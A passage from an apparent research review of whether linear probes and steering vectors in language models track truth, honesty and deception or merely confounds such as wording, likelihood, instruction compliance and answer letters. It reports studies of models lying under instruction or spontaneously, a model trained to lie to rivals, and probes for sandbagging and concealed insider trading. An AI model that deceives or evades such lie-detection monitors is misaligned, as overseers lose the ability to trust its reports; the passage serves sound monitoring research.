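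Human ratings of free-form answers showed a different pattern. In DeepSeek, steering raised the rate of correct statements by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without an unacceptable loss when the user was right. In Qwen, the gain was under 2 points and did not pass. A comparison with random or shuffled-label directions could not have revealed this difference, because it measures only whether a vector moves the chosen score more than those directions do.

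A broader experiment in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) is more favorable to steering. It tested difference-of-means directions for seven behaviors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at 109 combinations of layer and strength chosen in advance. Steering with these directions raised the average probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on held-out questions. Random and shuffled-label directions had average effects close to zero.

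For shuffled directions, however, an average near zero is mostly due to symmetry. Flipping all the signs reverses the vector, so for every direction that points toward the real one, another is equally likely to point away from it. The spread of their effects is a more useful comparison. Raj drew 20 directions of each kind at every setting and counted how often the effect of steering exceeded the 97.5th percentile of theirs.

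| Comparison directions | Settings where steering exceeded the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|
| Isotropic, equal length | 96% |
| Isotropic, equal KL divergence | 84% |
| Sign-randomized pairs, equal length | 72.5% |

Matching by KL divergence made the random directions harder to beat, and shuffled directions were harder still. The figure for shuffled directions ranged from 53 percent in Llama 3.1 to 96 percent in Llama 2. With only 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile is close to the highest value, so a single high-scoring shuffle can decide the outcome. If the cosines were distributed as in the Qwen3-14B data, where about one shuffled direction in twenty exceeded 0.9, a set of 20 would contain at least one near-copy about 60 percent of the time. Raj's results show that most of these vectors do more than generic disturbances, but that shuffling the same pairs often produces a direction that is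 hard to beat.

### A scrambled cue direction

Comparing a very accurate readout with a shuffled-label baseline can also expose a problem. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation of an answer uses what caused the answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain the choice, the models seldom mentioned the expert.

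Eftekharizadeh then looked for the cue in the activations. For each question, the pair difference is the activation under a cue naming one wrong option minus the activation under a cue naming another. A linear model that assigns one vector to each option letter predicted these differences on held-out questions with an $R^2$ of 0.95 in Llama-3.2-3B. The cue direction for a question is the difference between the vectors of the two letters its cues name.

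Ablating this direction after the model had answered shifted the start of its explanation by only 0.28 percent of the shift that replacing the cue itself would cause, but the confidence interval excluded zero. In all three random seeds, the effect was larger than that of ablating a covariance-matched random direction. From these results alone, a researcher could have reported that the explanation depends on the cue.

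A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled option letters reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the cue direction's effect. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that this share be reliably below 50 percent, so the cue direction failed the test.

The rank of the labels is a likely explanation. With at most seven letters, the fitted letter vectors span at most six dimensions, and they explain nearly all the variation in the pair differences ($R^2 = 0.95$). A scrambled fit recombines the same differences, so its direction lies almost entirely within these six dimensions. Two random directions in six dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt6\approx0.41$, far above the usual 0.02 or less in the full space. Because ablation ignores sign, scrambled directions that point the opposite way do not cancel out the others' effects, whereas in steering they do.

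The scrambled direction's success therefore has the same two possible explanations as the anti-sycophancy result. It may depend on the general region where the model represents option letters rather than on which letter the expert named. Or it may depend on the named letter in a way that this comparison cannot isolate. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment did not establish that the model used the cue. Scrambling also changed which letters appeared together in the fitted pairs, so the two directions differ in more than the meaning of their labels.

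Ablation makes it harder to match doses, because two unit vectors can remove very different amounts. Eftekharizadeh found that the scrambled directions removed about as much as the real one, with typical ratios between 0.83 and 1.04. The covariance-matched directions removed about 1.9 times as much and still had less effect.

The same measurement weakened the study's one positive result. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the activation's component along the cue direction with its value under the other cue met all the preset criteria. But this replacement changed the activation about three times as much as replacements along the scrambled directions did, and about twelve times as much as those along the covariance-matched directions, so the size of the edit could explain its larger effect.

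## Truth and honesty directions tested on other datasets

A direction that responds to the wording of an instruction can still pass a shuffled-label test, because shuffling the labels leaves the prompts unchanged. To change the prompts, researchers fit a direction on one dataset and test it on a second, where the concept is the same but the features that accompanied it in the first are missing or reversed.

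### Two ways to build the contrast

Marks and Tegmark used templates to write statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", with one true and one false version for each city. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so a statement that ends in "China" is no more likely to be false than any other. They took the activation at the closing full stop and computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements.

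This design balances the country names but not how predictable the statements are. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to its text was 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words. With "not" added, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns a higher probability to "France" than to any other country, although "France" makes the statement false.

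To separate truth from probability, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish words but worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false. Truth probes that work on both kinds of data must therefore respond to something other than probability.

Their steering results separate truth from probability less clearly. They added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's answer moved toward the one it gives for true statements, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a full shift). In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from city statements scored 0.77, and the one from probable and improbable text scored 0.70. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in this test set, which makes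 their effects hard to separate.

Zou and colleagues paired two different instructions with the same true statement. Each prompt told the model to pretend to be "an honest person" or "a dishonest person" making statements about the world. The first principal component of the pair differences distinguished the two instructions with more than 90 percent accuracy on held-out examples. Every statement was true, so nothing in the data required the direction to depend on whether a statement was true.

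| Data | Positive example | Negative example | What else goes with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Paris is in France | Paris is in Egypt | How closely the city and country are associated, and how probable the text is |
| City statements and negations | Also: Paris is not in Egypt | Also: Paris is not in France | Whether the claim is widely believed or easy to verify |
| Honesty instructions | A true statement after "honest" | The same statement after "dishonest" | The word itself, the role the model plays, and whether the statement follows the instruction |

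Zou and colleagues found that their honesty score also distinguished a scenario where the model admitted to copying homework from one where it lied to the police. In another scenario, the score flagged phrases such as "too high that it would raise suspicion", where the model was only discussing how a lie would be received. They took this to mean that the direction also picks up thoughts about lying, which makes it a less specific lie detector.

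### How negation turns a truth probe upside down

Marks and Tegmark suggested that two features could explain how truth probes behave on negated statements. One feature follows truth everywhere, and the other follows truth in affirmative statements and its opposite in negated ones, as association between city and country does. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and let the activation be

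$$h=(t,\;k\,t\,p),$$

where $k$ is the strength of the second feature relative to the first. The difference of means points along $(1,k)$ for affirmative statements and along $(1,-k)$ for negated ones. On negated statements, the direction from affirmative ones gives the score

$$(1,k)\cdot(t,-kt)=(1-k^2)\,t .$$

| $k$ | Cosine between the two directions | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
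| 3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

The same two features, at different strengths, can thus produce opposite, orthogonal or aligned directions. In all three rows, the direction $(1,0)$ classifies every statement correctly. Fitting on affirmative and negated statements together finds this direction because the second feature cancels. Two orthogonal probes are therefore not evidence that the model lacks a shared truth direction.

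Real models pass through all three cases from early layers to late ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. Their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but high by the middle layers.

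They also measured how much truth-related variance lay along each of the two features. At layer 7, the feature that reverses under negation accounted for about 0.38 and the general one for about 0.1, so $k$ was roughly 2. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33, so $k$ was about 1. In later layers, the general feature dominated. An earlier proposal that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace was based on layer 12. Poulis and colleagues argue that it describes a transition rather than a fixed property of the model.

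Probes for arithmetic statements and for statements that required counting several cities became accurate in much later layers than probes for simple facts. A probe can therefore fail to transfer at one layer just because the model has not yet computed the answer there.

### Searching for truth without labels

Before most of these tests, researchers had hoped to find truth without labels that might carry a confound. Contrast-consistent search fits a probe $p$ to pairs in which the same question ends in "yes" ($x^+$) or "no" ($x^-$), and for each pair it minimizes

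$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes a probe that isn't confident. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that, for any yes-or-no property of the questions, there is a probe that makes both terms zero. The probe outputs $p(x^+)=q$ and $p(x^-)=1-q$, where $q$ is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe.

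Their experiments showed that unsupervised methods often find a feature other than the correct answer. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative, and "Shed" to the other half. On activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent. Clustering and principal components separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did contrast-consistent search from many of its random starting points. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the methods recovered Alice's opinion.

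Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Labels help specify the intended feature, but they cannot distinguish it from another feature that has the same value on every training example.

### Lie detectors tested on role-play

The most direct test of which features honesty probes depend on is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., September 2026), which tests whether the probes flag falsehoods when a model plays a character who believes them. Each of its 15 system prompts describes a different persona, such as a staunch flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal citizen of Orwell's Oceania, without telling the model how to answer.

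Each of the 1,486 questions has a clear yes-or-no answer that the persona gets wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. A language model filtered the answers, and a researcher then checked them by hand.

In this form, you can tell which answers are false from the system prompt alone. To remove that cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, a condition they call shared-persona prefill. The persona would be less likely to give the true answer, which also goes against the instruction to play the part.

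They built three smaller datasets to examine these features one at a time, and in each, the feature always favors the false answer.

- Likelihood: the prompt shows a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. The model then finds the wrong answer to the next question more probable in all 100 pairs.
- Persona belief: the system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 times 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The two answers are 42 and 13.
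- Instruction compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is "(13)", in the wrong format, and the incorrect answer is "[11]", in the right one. Other prompts ask for parentheses, so the type of bracket does not give the answer away.

The table gives selected AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Values near 0 mean that the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

| Probe, by its training data | Own system prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
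|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat answers | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honesty instructions (Zou and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Similar instructions, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
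| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe: statements and forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the earlier probes look like good lie detectors when tested with their own system prompts, but two of those in the table fall below chance when the persona prompt is shared. On the compliance test, every earlier probe scored below 0.4 except one that is not in the table. That probe scored 0.96 but fell far below 0.5 on two of the other four tests.

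The compliance result fits the way Zou and colleagues built their pairs. A true statement follows the instruction to be honest and violates the instruction to be dishonest, so compliance matches the label on every training example. But the probe trained on plain statements, with no instructions, scored just as low. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest may link falsehood with disobedience. In that case the two features are linked in the model as well as in the dataset.

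The two probes built from honesty instructions had nearly the same training data but scored 0.82 and 0.44 with a shared persona, so training data alone does not explain the scores. The probes also differ in fitting method and layer. A control placed both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt, where likelihood and compliance favor the true answer. Most of the earlier probes improved in this control, but the Zou direction fell to 0.60, so likelihood and compliance cannot fully account for its scores.

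Results also varied between models. With a shared persona, the Zou direction scored 0.20 in Gemma 3 and 0.55 in Gemma 4. On the compliance test, the probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt scored 0.03 in Llama and 0.99 in Gemma 3.

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe's training data to counter these confounders. They combined true and false statements with questions that carried an instruction such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is yes. The probe had to score the correct answer as honest even though that answer disobeyed the instruction and was very improbable. Perfect scores on likelihood and compliance therefore mostly confirm that the design worked. The persona results are better evidence because the training data contained no personas, but in the shared-persona test the true answer is again disobedient and improbable.

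Other design differences also contributed. Reading the plain-text probe at the token that ends the model's turn, instead of at the end of the statement, raised its score on the personas' own prompts from 0.63 to 0.90. Adding the forced wrong answers to the chat version then raised the score from 0.90 to 0.98.

The new probe averaged at least 0.90 across personas in all three models, but it scored only 0.69 for the British wizard persona in Gemma 3 with a shared prompt. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three small datasets but only 0.17 with a shared persona. There are probably other untested confounders.

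How bad these scores are depends partly on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant. A detector that measured whether the speaker believes its own words would correctly classify a flat-earther as sincere, but it would score below 0.5 in the shared-persona test. The low scores show that the earlier probes do not reliably measure the model's default belief, which users need if they want correct information.

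### Orthogonal directions or a shared one?

Probes often transfer poorly from one task to another, even when the data doesn't deliberately set truth against another feature. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven question-answering datasets, including ones on general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They concluded in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that each task has its own truth direction.

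In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The main exceptions were the probes for two general-knowledge datasets, which had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few coordinates, most pairs shared less than 15 percent of them. Probes trained on six tasks scored much lower on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. No weighted sum of the other six probes could replace the seventh task's probe either.

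In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and specialized truth directions coexist. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the other four. The probes did not transfer to sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. Their AUROC on these lies was about 0.55, where chance is 0.5.

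A single probe trained on all the domains together performed well on each one. Ying and colleagues infer from this that a general direction exists even where probes trained on individual domains do not recover it.

However, a jointly trained probe can also succeed when the tasks use separate directions. Suppose each of seven tasks uses its own axis, as in the earlier example of a concept that depends on context. The sum of the seven axes then classifies correctly in every task, although its cosine with each axis is only $1/\sqrt7\approx0.38$. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that the sum of their separately trained probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets, and both came close to the task-specific probes.

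Leaving one domain out of the joint training distinguishes a shared direction from a sum of separate ones, because only a shared direction should carry over to the omitted domain. Azizian and colleagues found evidence for separate directions in their tasks using this test. Ying and colleagues found evidence for a shared direction among their five types from transfer between single types, which involves no joint training.

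The two results can both be right because they concern different targets. A model may represent that a familiar statement is false but have no signal that it has just made an arithmetic mistake.

Ying and colleagues also included a domain that defines honesty differently. It pairs true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and it labels the true statements as lies because they violate what the user expects. A probe trained on this domain scored 0.28 on the five ordinary types, as expected when the labels are nearly reversed. By contrast, von Klinski and colleagues label a true but disobedient answer as honest in their forced-wrong-answer data. No probe can fit both sets of labels, so a direction that is general in one study may be confounded by the standards of the other.

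### Measuring the angle between probes

Low cosines between probes are weaker evidence for separate directions than they appear. Activations vary along relatively few dimensions, fewer than 100 of 8,192 in Ying and colleagues' data, and a probe's weights on the other dimensions barely affect its scores. They therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations in the test data:

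$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}} .$$

Take two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 0.01, and two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, so they look almost opposite. The weighted cosine is

$$\frac{9-1}{9+1}=0.8 ,$$

because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent. The 98 percent figure is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of these probes was trained on that domain and separates its classes almost perfectly, so a probe that agrees closely with it must also do well. The weighted cosine can explain transfer only after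 the fact, because computing it requires a probe trained on the new domain, which a user of a lie detector would not have.

After removing several general directions, Ying and colleagues found more specialized ones that separated true from false within a single domain but were close to chance on the others. Steering Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions had small effects. On average, the specialized directions raised the log probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specialized ones, which would fit the example of the seven axes.

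How well truth probes transfer to sycophantic lies also depends on the model's later training. Probes trained on four of the ordinary truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version. The kinds of data were the same, so some failures to transfer reflect a change in the model itself.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

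Most honesty directions come from models that researchers instructed to lie, but a monitor would need to catch lies that models tell without being instructed to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared both kinds of lying in Llama-3.1-70B. In every case, the system prompt stated a fact and the user asked about it. For instructed deception, the prompts included an instruction to be honest or deceptive. For spontaneous deception, they included a motive to deceive instead, and another language model judged which answers were deceptive.

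| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception performed almost as well on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception transferred somewhat less well to spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it generalizes better. The labels in the instructed data also matched the instructions exactly, which gave the probe a shortcut that the spontaneous data lacks.

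The difference-of-means directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabricated answers and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. A cosine of 0.5 would arise, for example, if a shared component made up half of each vector's squared length and the remaining components were orthogonal. The shared component could reflect deception itself or another property of deceptive answers that appears in both settings, such as disagreement with the fact in the system prompt.

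For steering, the asymmetry was reversed, and the instructed direction had the larger effect. Adding it raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the direction from spontaneous deception raised the score to 46. In a small set of scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer, subtracting the instructed direction made 97 percent of the answers honest, compared with 86 percent for the spontaneous direction and 35 percent for random directions.

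### What a failed swap can mean

A direction may fail on a new dataset because it depended on an incidental feature of the old one. The model may instead use several real directions, only one of which was found with the training data. Or the direction may still rank the new examples correctly, but the cutoff between the classes has moved.

| Explanation | What to do next | Result that supports it |
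|---|---|---|
| Incidental feature | Refit on data in which the feature is unrelated or opposed to the label, then test on a third dataset | The new direction transfers |
| Several real directions | Balance the known features, train on all domains but one and test on the one left out | Transfer still fails, although a probe trained on that domain succeeds |
| Shifted threshold | Keep the direction and compute AUROC, or choose a new cutoff from a few examples | AUROC is high, and accuracy recovers |

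When a probe's accuracy falls on a new dataset, the threshold is the easiest thing to check. Suppose that true statements score 1 and false ones −1 in the training data, with a cutoff at 0, and that a new prompt format adds 3 to every score. True statements now score 4 and false ones 2, so the probe labels every statement true. Accuracy falls to 50 percent, but the AUROC is still 1 because true statements still score higher than false ones. The same thing may have happened in Luikham's data, where a three-way probe trained on instructed answers recognized over 99 percent of honest spontaneous answers but only 16 percent of fabrications, so it called most answers honest. Computing the AUROC for each class would show whether the probe still ranked the answers correctly.

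A moved cutoff cannot explain the compliance results, because they are AUROCs, which do not depend on a cutoff. An AUROC can still be misleading if a change of prompt affects only one class. In the persona data with separate system prompts, the prompt could raise the scores of all the true answers and make a probe look better than it is.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tests the common interpretation that a truth probe's AUROC far below 0.5 is a sign that the model has hidden or lost the truth. It uses a game where a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted on those conversations could represent either. With rivals they are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for truth is $a$, its AUROC for the prescribed answer must be $1-a$.

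Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe fitted on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the bit. However, the second probe was also fitted on about twice as many examples, and because the prompt stated the bit, it may have detected a copy of the input retained in the activations.

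Probes fitted on identical labels were not always inverted. Some models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and in those models the probes fitted on allies scored 0.82 and 0.97. The labels are consistent with two interpretations, and which one a fitted probe follows depends on the model.

Refitting the probe for every condition can also make the representation of truth appear to change when it hasn't. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and fitted a new probe for each. On conversations with rivals, the AUROCs of these probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the representation. A single probe fitted on a reference prompt and left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For the most extreme prompt, both the refitted probe and the unchanged one had perfect scores on held-out conversations with allies.

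Refitting on balanced data, the test for an incidental feature, also works for some ordinary factual errors. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) appended "True" or "False" to a model's answers and trained probes to predict whether that word was right. Each answer, correct or incorrect, appears equally often with either word, so neither the answer's style nor the word alone predicts the label. In Gemma 2 2B, the balanced probe scored slightly lower than a conventional one on its own dataset (0.76 against 0.77) but higher on two new ones (0.74 against 0.65 and 0.65 against 0.54). Across three models, it scored higher in five of six comparisons on new datasets. The two kinds of probe also use different tokens, so balance may not explain all of the improvement.

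Because small neural networks beat linear probes, Bhandari and colleagues also conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the correctness signal. Their labels give another reason to expect this gap. If correctness is $c$ and the appended word is $s$, each coded as 1 or −1, the label is the product $cs$. When activations contain $c$ and $s$ on separate axes, their average is the same for both values of the product, so a linear probe can do no better than chance even if correctness is perfectly one-dimensional.

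A probe may also fail on new datasets even when its training data contained a direction that transfers, because other features predicted the label better in the training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B to a few principal components of the training activations. With the right components, the probes did nearly as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

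To avoid using the new data, the selection of components relied on a language model, which looked at the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast resembled deception in general. This closed 78 percent of the gap on a dataset about concealed insider trading, but only 25 percent on one about deliberate underperformance. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily appeared to encode surface features of its training data.

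## Steering vectors tested with other prompts and answer formats

Researchers can test a steering vector as they would a probe, by extracting it once, freezing it and changing the prompts or the answer format. This test matters because they often extract vectors from multiple-choice questions and score them on more questions of the same form, so a higher score can come from the concept or from the answer format. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the positive and negative prompts may also differ in length, syntax and framing.

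### Effects that vary from question to question

Contrastive activation addition, a popular steering method, uses questions with two options, (A) and (B). The researcher appends one letter or the other to each question and records the activation at that letter. The steering vector is the mean activation for answers that match the target behavior minus the mean for answers that do not.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied this recipe to 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. Most of the datasets were about a model's stated traits, such as narcissism or a willingness to have its goals changed. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths and measured how steeply the logit difference between the two options rose with strength. For several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half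 of the test questions.

Tan and colleagues balanced the answer labels, so that A and B were each the matching answer in half of the pairs, as were "Yes" and "No". The vectors still worked better when the intended answer had a particular letter or word. One dataset about accepting new goals was easier to steer toward B, and one about self-awareness toward A. In some datasets this bias explained a large part of the variation between questions. Balancing removes a constant letter shift from the average, but the model can still respond differently to the same vector depending on which letter labels the answer.

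They also changed the system prompt or the user's message between extraction and testing. Vectors that steered well under the original prompt mostly steered well under the new one, with rank correlations across datasets of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, though the effects were smaller on average. Vectors tended to carry over less well when the new prompt changed the unsteered model's behavior more. This is a practical problem because people usually steer to get behavior that a model doesn't normally show.

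The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models (rank correlation 0.769), so Tan and colleagues consider steerability mostly a property of the dataset. The same quirks of the data may affect both models, or, as they mention, different models may learn similar concepts. All the changed prompts kept the two-option format, so these tests cannot show how much of the effect depends on that format.

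### Agreement among pair differences

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a property of the training pairs that predicts how well steering works. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets from the same collection. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent depending on the dataset.

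Their main predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine between the pair differences $d_i$ and the steering vector $v$:

$$\bar c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i\cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

High agreement means that the matrix of pair differences is close to rank one. If all the differences have the same length, the share of their squared length that lies along $v$ is the average squared cosine, which is at least $\bar c^2$. An agreement of 0.9 therefore means that at least 81 percent of the squared length lies along $v$. This share is the square of the statistic $A$ from the shuffled-label test. A rank-one matrix does not imply high agreement, because differences that alternate between $d$ and $-d$ also have rank one but average to zero.

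A coherent concept and a shared template both produce high agreement. In the earlier low-noise example, agreement was high even though most of the common direction came from wording.

A comparison of seven prompt types suggests that templates have this effect in practice. Some prompts ended with the answer letter. Others began with an instruction or five worked examples that encouraged the behavior in one member of each pair and discouraged it in the other, and the rest combined these elements. Vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 across prompt types, but no type steered clearly better than the others.

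In Braun's thesis, instructions and worked examples raised the agreement among pair differences. With an instruction and no answer letter, a vector built from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from the full set. Every pair in such a set contains the same two instructions, so much of the extra agreement probably comes from the template. That would explain why the extra agreement didn't improve steering.

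Agreement can also understate how consistent a concept is. Suppose the concept shift $c$ is the same in every pair, while the letter shift $a$ is perpendicular to $c$, three times as long, and added in half of the pairs and subtracted in the rest. The letter shifts cancel in the average, leaving exactly $c$. But each pair difference is $c+a$ or $c-a$, so the agreement is only about 0.32. A low value is therefore weak evidence that a concept lacks a single direction.

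Braun and colleagues found a second predictor, the distance between the two classes along the steering vector relative to their spread. The classes overlapped in datasets that were hard to steer. The thesis reports that other linear classifiers separated the classes even in one such dataset, but this was on the 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers, where even random labels would usually be separable.

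### Concepts whose direction depends on the question

Low agreement can mean that the prompt pairs are noisy, or that the concept's direction changes with the topic. Robertson and colleagues distinguished these cases by combining five prompt pairs with 100 questions for each of 20 concepts, such as apathy or a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking. This gave 500 pair differences per concept at each layer.

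Let $\gamma$ be the average cosine between two pair differences that share a question, and $\lambda$ the average cosine between two that do not. Only 1,000 of the 124,750 possible combinations share a question, so the overall average is

$$\mathcal A\approx0.008\,\gamma+0.992\,\lambda .$$

Robertson and colleagues define concept granularity as $\gamma/\mathcal A$. Two invented concepts show what it adds.

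| Concept | Same question, $\gamma$ | Different questions, $\lambda$ | Overall, $\mathcal A$ | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pairs disagree everywhere | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Direction rotates between questions | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

Overall agreement is the same for both concepts. Better prompts might help with the first. For the second, the prompts already give similar directions on each question, but those directions differ between questions, so their average fits individual questions poorly.

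Concepts with higher granularity reached lower steering scores even after an extended search (correlation −0.46) and needed more trials to get close to their best score (correlation 0.44). Both correlations are moderate, and Robertson and colleagues describe them as a trend. The pair differences for one question also share its text, so incidental details of the question could affect the model in a way that looks like rotation of the concept.

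Agreement among the pair differences also helped in choosing a layer. When Robertson and colleagues limited the search to the 15 layers with the most agreement, the average number of trials needed fell from 13.7 to 8.2. The restriction noticeably reduced the best score in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept.

### Reassigning the answer letters

A vector that encodes the answer letter can produce both high agreement and a large steering effect. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) test for this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* Their method, Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation, keeps the vector fixed and changes what the letters stand for. Their main dataset, NormBank, contains behaviors that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for an engineer and expected of a chef.

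For the contrast between taboo and expected, the test has four steps:

1. Extract the vector from prompts that always list A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected. The vector is the average activation just before the answer in expected contexts minus the average in taboo contexts.
2. Freeze the vector, the layer and the steering strength.
3. Write test prompts about new situations in which A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal.
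4. Steer the model and measure which letters become more probable.

If the vector represents the meaning "expected", steering should raise A relative to B. If it represents the letter C, steering should raise C relative to A. With $\Delta s$ for the change that steering causes in a letter's log probability, the two effects are

$$\text{meaning}=\Delta s(A)-\Delta s(B),\qquad \text{letter}=\Delta s(C)-\Delta s(A).$$

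Under the original assignment, both effects equal $\Delta s(C)-\Delta s(A)$, so a test with the original letters cannot separate them.

Gao and colleagues repeated this for the other two contrasts between labels and for every way of assigning the three labels to the letters. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and steered each about three quarters of the way through its layers. The table gives averages over models and contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

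| Meaning of A, B, C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The letter effect is larger than the meaning effect under every new assignment. A researcher who tested only the original letters would have seen a shift 4.63 larger than that of random vectors and could have concluded that the vector controls social judgment.

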